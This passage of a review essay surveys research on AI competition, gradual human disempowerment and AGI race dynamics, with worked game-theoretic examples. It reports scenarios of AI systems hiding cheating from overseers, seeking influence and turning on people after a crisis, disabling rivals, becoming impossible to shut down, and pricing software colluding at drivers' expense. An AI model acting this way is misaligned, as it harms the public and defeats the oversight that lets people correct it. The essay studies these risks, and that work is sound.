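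Naci Cankaya argues in the LessWrong post *Multipolar Civilisation Depends on Maintaining an Attacker's Dilemma* (2026) that defence need not be perfect if attackers expect to be caught. Security experts often speak of a "defender's dilemma", in which the defender must stop every attack while the attacker needs only one success. The IRA made the same point after bombing the British prime minister's hotel in 1984, when it said that it had to be lucky only once. Cankaya replies that an attack usually has many stages, and the attacker must get through all of them unseen. If a plot has ten stages and each carries an independent ten per cent risk of discovery, the defender will discover it about 65 per cent of the time.

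A simple version of the attacker's decision shows why detection matters. Let *p* be the chance of being caught, *G* the gain from an attack that goes undetected and *C* the cost of being caught. Attacking pays if

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *C*

If an attacker gains 10 when undetected and loses 30 when caught, an attack is worthwhile at a 20 per cent chance of being caught, because the expected gain is 8 and the expected loss is 6. At 30 per cent it is not, because the expected gain falls to 7 and the expected loss rises to 9. Cankaya adds that bigger attacks should be easier to notice, partly because they involve more people who might talk, as Edward Snowden did about American surveillance.

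This works well for spying and sabotage, but it assumes that somebody will still be able to punish the attacker afterwards. If an AI disabled all its rivals at once, nobody would be left to punish it, so the defenders would have to discover the plan before it succeeded. The AI may also need fewer human accomplices who could expose it. Cankaya also acknowledges that some actors attack out of spite or historical grievance, whatever the odds. The post is free and short, and the parts on cryptography are easy to skip.

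States could also make peace more valuable. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law article by Peter Salib and Goldstein, proposes giving AI systems legal rights so that they can trade with people. Both sides would then gain far more from trade than from war. In an online exchange about the article, Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment on LessWrong, asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The article considers whether AIs would have a long-term interest in trading with humans. This matters because AIs would lose little by fighting if human labour became worthless to them.

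### A few years at best

Herd doubts that any balance between many AGIs would last. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), he assumes that researchers succeed and AGIs reliably follow their owners' orders. The first owners could use theirs for a "pivotal act", a decisive step to stop anyone else from building AGI. But this might start a nuclear war, and they may be too afraid to try. If they don't, more and more people would have an AGI that can improve itself. Eventually one owner would tell their AGI to hide, build factories and weapons out of sight, and strike first. Herd thinks the first owner to do this would probably win.

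He thinks that a handful of governments with superintelligent AI could coexist for a while, though "not indefinitely". Suppose each owner has a one per cent chance per year of launching an attack that nobody survives. With nine owners, the number of states with nuclear weapons today, the chance of disaster is about nine per cent a year, and humanity has a one per cent chance of lasting fifty years. With a hundred owners, the chance of disaster in the first year is 63 per cent. The numbers are invented, and so is the assumption that one attack would be fatal. Buterin and Cankaya hope to keep any single attack from being fatal.

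In the discussion about centralised power, a commenter suggested that a hundred AGIs might balance each other as countries do, with none holding more than a fifth of total power. The AGIs would know one another's strength so well that the weaker side would give way without a war. Herd answered that such a world would be too unstable to last "more than a few years", because explosives are easier to make than things that withstand them, and an attacker might hide its identity or frame a rival.

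Another participant thought that the AIs would merge instead, since war is wasteful and some deal is always better. Herd replied that an owner who cares mostly about the distant future might accept terrible losses now to control all of it. The participant conceded that one party might dominate the merger, depending on the weapons available. Even a fair merger would save people from war by creating a singleton, so the argument gives little support to multipolar outcomes.

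One reply to *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* points out that every AI owner will have superhuman advice. If a fight for total control would end in disaster, the AIs should foresee this and warn their owners. Such warnings would prevent wars that start from miscalculation, but they would do less about Fearon's commitment problem, which can lead even well-informed states to war.

A more promising reply is Fearon's point that a nuclear power is very hard to disarm. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that this may hold even against an early superintelligence, because the rival could notice the attempt and intervene first. This is a good reason to expect the nuclear powers to survive for some time. It is less reassuring if private owners also have superintelligent AI, because a hidden attacker with no cities to lose is hard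 to deter.

Herd's post mentions an analysis by Eli Tyre that makes the disagreement easier to settle. Tyre thinks a pivotal act becomes necessary if the decisive weapons favour either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and someone can develop them cheaply or secretly. He thinks these conditions are likely to hold because an aggressor will look for weapons that meet them. On this analysis, making weapons programmes harder to hide would help even if attack keeps its advantage.

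Herd himself hopes that the first few groups to build AGI will see the danger, stop everyone else from building it, and share the benefits widely enough to win other governments over. These groups would then use their systems to work out how to build an AI with good values of its own, and hand control to it. In the post, he asks readers to convince him that he is wrong.

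## The case that competition among many AI systems erodes human control

Herd expects a world of many AGIs to end when somebody attacks. Other writers think such a world could go badly wrong even if nobody starts a war or seizes power. They expect companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to AI systems because their rivals are doing so, until people can no longer take those decisions back. If they are right, people could lose control of all the AI systems even if those systems balance each other.

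### The production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any one person, company or machine causing it. In the first, competing tech companies sell software that analyses a firm's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff directly. Firms that use it outcompete firms that don't, so even reluctant boards eventually buy it.

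Firms with few human managers can negotiate faster, and benefit most when they deal with each other. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing gradually start to supply one another with everything they need. Critch calls this network the "production web". One of its companies then develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years machines have replaced nearly all the web's workers, who leave with generous pay-offs.

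Customers do well at first because the web sells them many goods at very low prices. But the low prices make the companies hard to regulate, since courts that judge competition by its effect on consumers find no harm. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow for them, and auditors no longer have a paper trail to follow. By the time people agree that something has gone badly wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut down the well-defended factories. The companies then use up resources that people need but machines don't: farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen.

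Every step up to the last makes money for the company that takes it, and most resemble things companies already do. The post's most enthusiastic reviewer still doubts that a large part of the economy would always adopt the most efficient method. Big companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may object to being served by machines. These frictions would slow the process but wouldn't stop it unless people used the extra time to change course.

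### Why changing one company would not help

Critch retells the story with software that replaces engineers before managers. In another version, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Every version ends the same way, and he calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever people, companies or machines carry out the steps.

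Critch's example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, says the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies, unions or a captured regulator, explains the outcome better than the choices of particular firms do.

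In the production web, competition keeps the process going, because a company that slows down loses business to one that doesn't. Critch therefore thinks fixing or closing a single company would achieve little. He wants AI systems to have strong preferences against harming people, and he also wants less competitive pressure. He admits that nobody has worked out how much pressure is tolerable.

Critch also argues that this could happen even if every AI system served its owner fairly well. In the discussion below the post, he describes an automated chief executive that meets its board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to stop holding them. It warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Each company's board wishes the others would stop doing this,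 but they can't reach an agreement.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that an AI is a textbook case of misalignment if it keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting away from what the owner really wants. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks it is dangerous to round "very nearly aligned" up to "aligned". If each decision has a 99.99 per cent chance of being faithful to the owner's wishes, the chance that 10,000 decisions are all faithful is only 37 per cent. But how much harm the errors do depends on whether anybody notices and corrects them.

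The post is free and takes about twenty minutes to read. Readers without a technical background can follow the stories easily and skip the survey of earlier research in the middle.

### How people could lose control gradually

Two years earlier, *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) had described a slow loss of control that starts with how developers train AI. Training a system to pursue something measurable is much easier than training it to pursue what people care about. For example, a police force can measure reported crimes but not the crimes it prevented. A powerful system that aims to reduce reports may learn to suppress complaints and hide its own failures.

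People will notice some of these problems and choose better measures. But as the world gets more complicated, they will need AI systems to do this too, and those systems will also have been trained on measurable goals. People may be getting richer throughout, so they may never all agree that things have gone wrong.

Christiano also worries that training will produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would behave well as long as good behaviour brought them more influence. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might set off a chain of failures so large that people could not recover, and the systems would have no more reason to cooperate. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said that people couldn't reverse course once they had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, because they would have nobody else to do it and the AI workers could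 stop them.

Christiano presents these as the main problems if researchers fail to make AI systems that try to do what their users want. Critch thinks that making such systems would not be enough. Christiano's post is better to read first because it is half as long and needs no background.

Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will change AI systems. He expects AIs to vary, other developers to copy successful designs, and some designs to spread faster than others. These are the conditions for natural selection. For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to make more money and more companies will copy it.

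*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, calls traits "selfish" if they expand AIs' influence at people's expense. An AI can have such traits without wanting power. For example, helping engineers build a successor that is more intelligent but harder to understand counts as selfish because it leaves people with less control.

Even a small advantage could matter, because new versions of AI can follow each other quickly. Suppose one AI in a hundred follows the looser rule, and these AIs make 2 per cent more copies of themselves in each generation than the others do. They would make up half of the population after about 230 generations, which is more than two centuries if a generation lasts a year, but less than eight months if it lasts a day.

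The difficulty with this argument is that people choose which AIs to copy, much as breeders choose which dogs to breed. If courts and customers punish companies whose AIs cheat, honest AIs may spread faster. Hendrycks expects companies to stop checking their AIs after months or years without needing to correct them, and an AI that hides its cheating well would then do better than an honest one. The comparison with evolution therefore adds little to the argument unless oversight is already weak.

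In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because companies and states need them. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does all this work, companies and governments might lose most of their reasons to listen to people, even if people can still vote.

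They compare such a government to a "rentier state", which lives on oil money and so depends less on its citizens' taxes and consent. Norway is a partial counterexample. It was a democracy before it found oil and still is, which suggests that good institutions can survive a change in who pays for them. But it still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and serve in its army, so it doesn't show that democracy would survive if the state no longer needed people for that work.

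Attempts to solve the problem in one part of society can make it worse in another. For example, if workers lose their wages, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend for their living on a government that no longer depends on them. People may also notice the problem late. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues include in their paper, wages rise for years as AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, then collapse shortly before full automation.

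Like the slow loss of control that Christiano describes, gradual disempowerment could happen even if no AI sought influence. The argument also applies, at least in part, to a singleton, because a world government with no foreign rivals might need its citizens as little as competing states would. Competition mainly makes the process harder to stop, because a country that limits AI to protect its people may fall behind one that doesn't.

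*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests measuring how many major decisions AI makes, restricting what AI systems may own, and giving people AI representatives to argue for their interests. It also says that nobody has a plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises its scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a fair point, since a financial crisis or a political backlash could interrupt it. *Gradual Disempowerment* is free and needs no technical knowledge, and its two-page summary is enough for readers who don't want the details.

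### Failures in groups of AI systems

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures among AI systems into three kinds. In miscoordination, systems with the same goal fail to act together. In conflict, systems with different goals end up worse off than they needed to be. In collusion, systems cooperate when people want them to compete. One case study of miscoordination is about driving systems that meet without having trained together.

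In the production web, the boards all want to slow down but fail to agree, while their automated companies cooperate very well with each other at everyone else's expense. Teaching AI systems to cooperate is therefore not enough to make people safer, because it also matters whom they cooperate with.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested how well AI systems share a resource. Groups of five language-model agents fished from a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. The fish that remain each month double, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills completely and they can keep fishing indefinitely. If each takes 12, they run out in the third month. Most of the models tested overfished the lake, and even the best one kept it stocked in fewer than 54 per cent of runs.

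Agents did better when they could talk to each other, and the most capable models did best. This somewhat supports the view that more advanced systems will cooperate well. The models are also old now, and agents in a simulated lake have much less at stake than companies do.

The best evidence of collusion comes from the German petrol market. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it, which suggests that the programs had learned not to undercut each other. The station owners profited at drivers' expense. Nobody lost control of anything important, but the case shows that AI systems can each do what their owners want and together harm everyone else.

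Hammond and colleagues also discuss seven risk factors, including selection pressures and the difficulty of making commitments that others will trust. Governments have begun to write about these risks too. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *risks and controls for multi agent systems report* (2026) has a section on failures in agent interaction and considers, among other approaches, restricting what agents are allowed to do.

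### Whether good advice would prevent it

The main objection to Critch is that the owners of well-aligned AI systems would see the danger and agree to avoid it. Christiano asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't tell its board where the company was heading. Another commenter added that many such executives would notice the same problem and could propose a joint solution. If food and oxygen were running short, aligned systems would presumably work as hard to secure them as they do to secure electricity.

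Carl Shulman, who has written widely on advanced AI, made the same argument about governments. He argued that the leading powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. Because a handful of governments control most of the world's economic and military power, only a few would have to agree, and they could give up some growth and still stay ahead of the rest. Shulman made an exception for a world in which AI lets small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone can stop them.

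Critch answered that the danger might never look urgent enough for leaders to meet. Suppose two countries both want to preserve human values, but some companies in one of them care only about efficiency. Their country gains a little each year. The other country lets similar companies grow to keep up, and by the time either government is alarmed, the companies are too powerful to control.

Christiano doubted that such companies would have much of an advantage. A company that cares about people can still invest nearly all its profits, because keeping people safe and comfortable would take only a small part of a very rich economy. He gave the example of an investor who saves 95 per cent of their income while the average is 99 per cent. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he reckoned, the investor's share will have fallen by about half. If wealth simply grows in proportion to the savings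 rate, the loss is only about a third, but an investor who saved 50 per cent would be left with about one per cent of their original share. Christiano's argument therefore works well only if protecting people doesn't mean giving up a large part of the growth that rivals enjoy.

The disagreement also depends on whether agreements can be enforced. Suppose two companies each earn 10 if both boards keep reviewing their AI's decisions. If only one board stops, its company earns 12 and the other earns 6. If both stop, each earns 8. Both companies earn more if neither board stops than if both do, but each earns more by stopping, whatever the other does. An honest AI adviser would give the boards these numbers, so good advice alone doesn't solve the problem. A fine of 3 for stopping would solve it, because a company whose board stopped would earn 9 instead of 10 if the other board kept reviewing,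 and 5 instead of 6 if the other board also stopped.

Shulman and Christiano therefore have to assume that governments can still fine or close an automated company, and that countries will agree not to attract companies by dropping the fine. Without a court, the companies would need to detect a rival's cheating quickly and be able to punish it. Critch has to assume that such agreements keep failing for many years, even though almost everyone involved would benefit from them and have very capable help drafting them. This is a strong assumption about companies in one country, where a government can pass a law, but it is easier to believe about rival great powers, which have no authority above them.

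In 2021 Critch estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that, this century, competing societies would give up control in this way and humanity would die out as a result. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3 per cent at most. Kulveit and colleagues report that by 2024 he had raised his estimate for extinction through gradual loss of control to 50 per cent. These are personal judgements, and Shulman thought reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk.

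Critch also mentions antitrust law as an obstacle, since regulators may treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as an illegal cartel. Lawmakers could exempt safety agreements, but they would have to stop companies from using the exemption to fix prices. The software at the German petrol stations seems to have fixed prices even without an agreement.

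## The case that racing is the main danger

Critch's automated companies take years to escape human control. A race to build the first superintelligence could do harm sooner, because a company or country may skip precautions to finish first. Writers who see this as the main danger worry more about how competitors behave during the race than about how many powers exist after it, since one competitor's mistake could destroy them all.

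### Why competitors cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model the race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams are trying to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

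A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the other teams. At an enmity of 0, it doesn't care which team succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. The leader would prefer complete safety, but its score would then be only 0.4, and the follower could beat it with a safety level of almost 0.6. The follower would do so, because an almost 60 per cent chance of its own success is worth more to it than the 0.5 it would get from the leader's success. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.8, which raises its score to 0.6. To win now, the follower would have to cut its safety to 0.4, which would be worth 0.4 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5), so the follower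 gains nothing by cutting its safety that far. The leader wins with its safety at 0.8, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster.

In general, the leader's safety level is the gap between the two best teams divided by their enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity in the example rises to 1, the chance of disaster rises to 60 per cent. If enmity stays at 0.5 but the gap shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

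The effect of extra teams is easiest to see when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its precautions is more likely to win, but it adds to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those cases make up half the total with two teams but only a fifth with five, so a team has less to lose by cutting precautions in the five-team race.

With *n* teams, and a maximum of 1 in each case, the safety levels are:

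- if nobody knows any team's capability, *s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)
- if each team knows only its own, *s* = *c* / (*e* × *n* − *e* + 1)
- if every team knows them all, the winner's *s* = gap / *e*

This table shows the resulting chance of disaster when *µ* is 2, which means capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
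|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because a team that learns it is weak has little to lose by gambling, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its precautions. A leader that knows it is far ahead becomes more careful, but in this table that doesn't offset the added risk from close races.

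Neither pattern always holds. If *µ* is 1 and two teams have an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56 per cent when each knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when each also knows the other's. Adding teams can also reduce the risk. If *µ* is 5, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capabilities, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

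The result depends heavily on three assumptions. One is that the first AI built decides the outcome, so nobody can correct the winner's mistake. Another is that every precaution slows a team down, which would be wrong if customers or regulators kept unsafe systems off the market. The third is that the teams choose only once and cannot make an agreement or respond to what the others do. The finding about information also covers only information about capabilities. If inspectors checked each team's precautions, teams could make their own restraint conditional on everyone else's.

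Armstrong and his co-authors recommend building trust between teams and merging projects. Merging moves the world towards a single project, and so towards the concentration of power that Davidson and colleagues fear. Armstrong's paper is free to read, and readers need some calculus to follow its formulas but not the three pages that discuss them.

### When rivals can hold back

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask when two countries would choose to race. Each can develop AGI steadily or accelerate. The country that develops it first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance *x* of being first. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents shared dangers such as losing control of the AI.

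Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 20 per cent. A country can then expect these payoffs:

| What the countries do | If the shared cost is 10 | If the shared cost is 30 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both develop steadily | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 54 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| It holds back alone | 26 | 6 |

At a shared cost of 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither accelerated. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. At a cost of 30, a country that expects its rival to hold back does best to hold back too. Two countries that trust each other can both stay out of the race if the shared cost is higher than (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*), which is 24 here.

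In both columns, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too. This follows from the assumption that one reckless country creates as much danger as two. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations, and changing it can reverse the result. If the cost were 30 with one country accelerating and 60 with both, a country facing a racing rival would have a payoff of 0 if it accelerated and 6 if it held back. Each country would then do best to hold back whatever the other did.

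They also consider countries that choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. In the dilemma above, accelerating alone is worth an extra 14 in the round when AGI arrives. If steady development earns 1 more than accelerating in every earlier round, the better choice depends on how likely AGI is to arrive. At a 10 per cent chance in each round, accelerating gains 1.4 on average and loses 0.9, so it is worthwhile. At 5 per cent, it gains 0.7 and loses 0.95, so it is not. Cooperation therefore gets harder as governments come to think AGI is near. The example favours cooperation, since faster development may well earn more than steady development even before AGI arrives. Countries would then need the threat of a future race to deter each other from accelerating.

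The report is free and short, and policymakers can read it without the appendix. RAND has since published a follow-up, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), in which dangers that build up over time could make cooperation possible.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that two profit-seeking firms might restrain themselves without government intervention. In its model, each firm can develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum, and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. Once the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

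For example, suppose racing adds 10 points a year to a firm's capability and safety research advances by 5. Two firms that start level with safety research and race for a year will be 5 points ahead of it, and would then have to pause for a year to let it catch up. Suppose also that each firm's profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both race and by 5 per cent if both keep pace with safety research. Racing forever is then the worse choice for both if it carries a constant risk of disaster of more than about 5 per cent a year. But a firm could gain still more by racing while the other kept pace with safety research, so a risk just above 5 per cent may not be enough to stop them racing.

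Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race if the risk is low. If it is high, the leader stops some distance ahead of safety research and waits while the follower catches up. At intermediate levels either pattern can sustain itself, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other. Faster safety research and more patient firms make restraint more likely, though even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race. Firms that have already gone too far ahead of safety research keep racing, perhaps because a pause would leave them in danger for a long time before it did any good.

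Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model, because a firm that hides its progress can build a large lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to the Precipice* reaches the opposite conclusion because its teams move only once and cannot react. Real developers watch each other for years, so the newer model is the better guide on this point. But it has only two firms, and it assumes that both know how far safety research has progressed, though AI companies disagree about this. The paper is a free preprint with a readable introduction, but the rest is written for economists.

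Someone has to enforce restraint where the private rewards are too large. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare ways of governing AI in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. They conclude that governance below the national level reduces some risks but is not enough when people gain more from a harmful act than they lose through others' disapproval. Emery-Xu's website has a free copy.

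### Why the reasons to race may be reasons not to

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two beliefs held by supporters of an American race to superintelligence. One is that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They don't defend either belief, but argue that anyone who holds both should expect a race to end badly.

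Like Aschenbrenner, they think a rival would be tempted to attack before the project finished. It could hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories. The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals didn't grasp the importance of superintelligence, but then they wouldn't be racing it. It could also try to keep the project secret, but a project of that size is hard to hide. The rival might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for either side to slow down for safety. The United States would lose its lead if the rival could steal the technology, but preventing theft would give the rival more reason to attack.

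*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) provides some support from role-playing games. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, losing states in those games regularly resorted to military conflict. Such games show what people find plausible, but players don't have to live with the consequences of a war.

Even a state that avoided war could lose control of its own AI. Katzke and Futerman think the advantage would be decisive only if AI improved so fast that rivals could not keep up. Developers would then have very little time to learn to control each new system, and any system that gave a decisive advantage would by definition be able to defeat the world's armies if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could stage a coup of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe, so an American victory could end the democracy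 that the race was supposed to protect.

This is a strong reply to people like Aschenbrenner, who hold both beliefs. It is much weaker against someone who wants a modest economic and military lead over China and doesn't expect superintelligence to overturn the nuclear balance. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and say a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

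They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back if the other does. In their example, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. (Their table prints the 2 and the 0 in the reverse of the usual order.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than about 11 per cent. This is why they think inspections could be "far from perfect" and still work.

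Another example in the same paper is much less encouraging. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control. It thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. A treaty would change its mind only if it made the United States more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build superintelligence.

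The two examples differ because a government that races alone does very badly in one and fairly well in the other. Inspections therefore need to be more reliable when governments think winning would be less dangerous. A government that expects to control its superintelligence will demand near-certainty that its rivals are not racing.

Katzke and Futerman share Vaynman and Volpe's doubts about arms control for AI in general, but think good inspections are possible for superintelligence. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and because no economy would yet depend on superintelligence, inspectors would learn few other secrets. But companies also use enormous data centres to train and run commercial AI, and satellite images don't show which system is inside. According to Chatham House, a British policy institute, China cannot accept outside access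 to confidential training methods and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), the United States sees no reason to restrain its companies through a treaty, and enforceable agreements are politically out of reach for both countries at present.

*The Manhattan Trap* is free and easy to read, and its two-page summary covers the whole argument.

### War, defeat and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues name three risks of a race: a rival might win it, it might start a war, and everyone might lose control of AI. They explain how a war could start in more detail than Katzke and Futerman do. Governments can't count AI capability as they count missiles, so two rivals may each think they are stronger. A country might enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its computers. A losing state might let AI decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, and the Soviet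 "dead hand" system is a partial precedent for this. Taiwan could also be a cause of war, because China claims it and much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there.

They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack first. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over seemingly harmless computer research. That could change if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

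People who make this case worry most about losing control of AI. A race takes time and money away from safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. Proponents also point to the "unilateralist's curse": when several actors can each take a dangerous step, the least cautious one decides for everybody. If ten developers each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one will go ahead is about 40 per cent.

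Fear of defeat could make governments accept such risks knowingly. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks and colleagues that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when scientists considered whether an atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere. He thought it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

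A 2023 survey has been cited as evidence that the danger is real. In it, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey is a useful record of expert opinion, but nobody has a good track record of forecasting such systems.

The newer paper takes several of its arguments from an earlier free preprint, *Against Racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which two of its three authors wrote. One of these arguments, which does not help the case against racing, is that better methods may eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so an agreement that restricts large data centres might only delay it.

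### If only one side slows down

The usual reply is that if a country holds back, a less careful rival will take the lead. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this reasoning and quotes a typical version of it: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

*Racing to the Precipice* gives the reply some support. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. If the leader's capability in the earlier example fell from 1.4 to 1.1, its safety level would drop from 0.8 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster would rise from 20 to 80 per cent. But the model assigns capability by chance, so it doesn't show whether a country can widen its lead by racing. A rival may speed up in response.

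How the rival reacts to a slowdown matters at least as much as how careful it is already. Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance of finishing first, and the chance of disaster is 10 per cent if it wins and 30 per cent if its rival does. The total risk is 14 per cent. If the United States slows down until each side is equally likely to win, and neither becomes more careful, the risk rises to 20 per cent. But if the slower pace cuts the American risk to 4 per cent and the rival's to 15 per cent, the total falls to 9.5 per cent. People who favour racing and people who favour restraint therefore have to make opposite assumptions about whether the rival would use the extra time to become more careful.

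Rendall and colleagues answer that the United States may not be the careful competitor. The Trump administration wants "global AI dominance" but, in their view, has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals.

They also recommend that rival countries share what they learn about keeping AI safe, which doesn't require a country to slow down. Each has reason to share because no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. The proposal is sensible, but methods that make an AI follow instructions reliably also make it more useful, so sharing them may speed up a rival.

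### Whether there is a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is largely an American invention. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that "US-associated actors" have constructed and promoted almost all of it. Some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the public does and benefit from policies that help them compete. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a free preprint that he wrote with three colleagues, examines their influence.

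Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. At least in public, China does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models.

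This is good evidence against a Chinese crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but weaker evidence about China's intentions, because a government planning a secret race would not announce it. Chinese companies are also more ambitious than official policy suggests. Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the company's ultimate goal.

AI companies are racing each other. Abraham and colleagues report that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged its AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. The US government has also adopted the language of a race. It called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that companies could start racing when states left them alone, and that states could also back their own companies or race each other directly.

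Even if China isn't racing now, it may start if it believes that the United States is, which would be Jervis's security dilemma again.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

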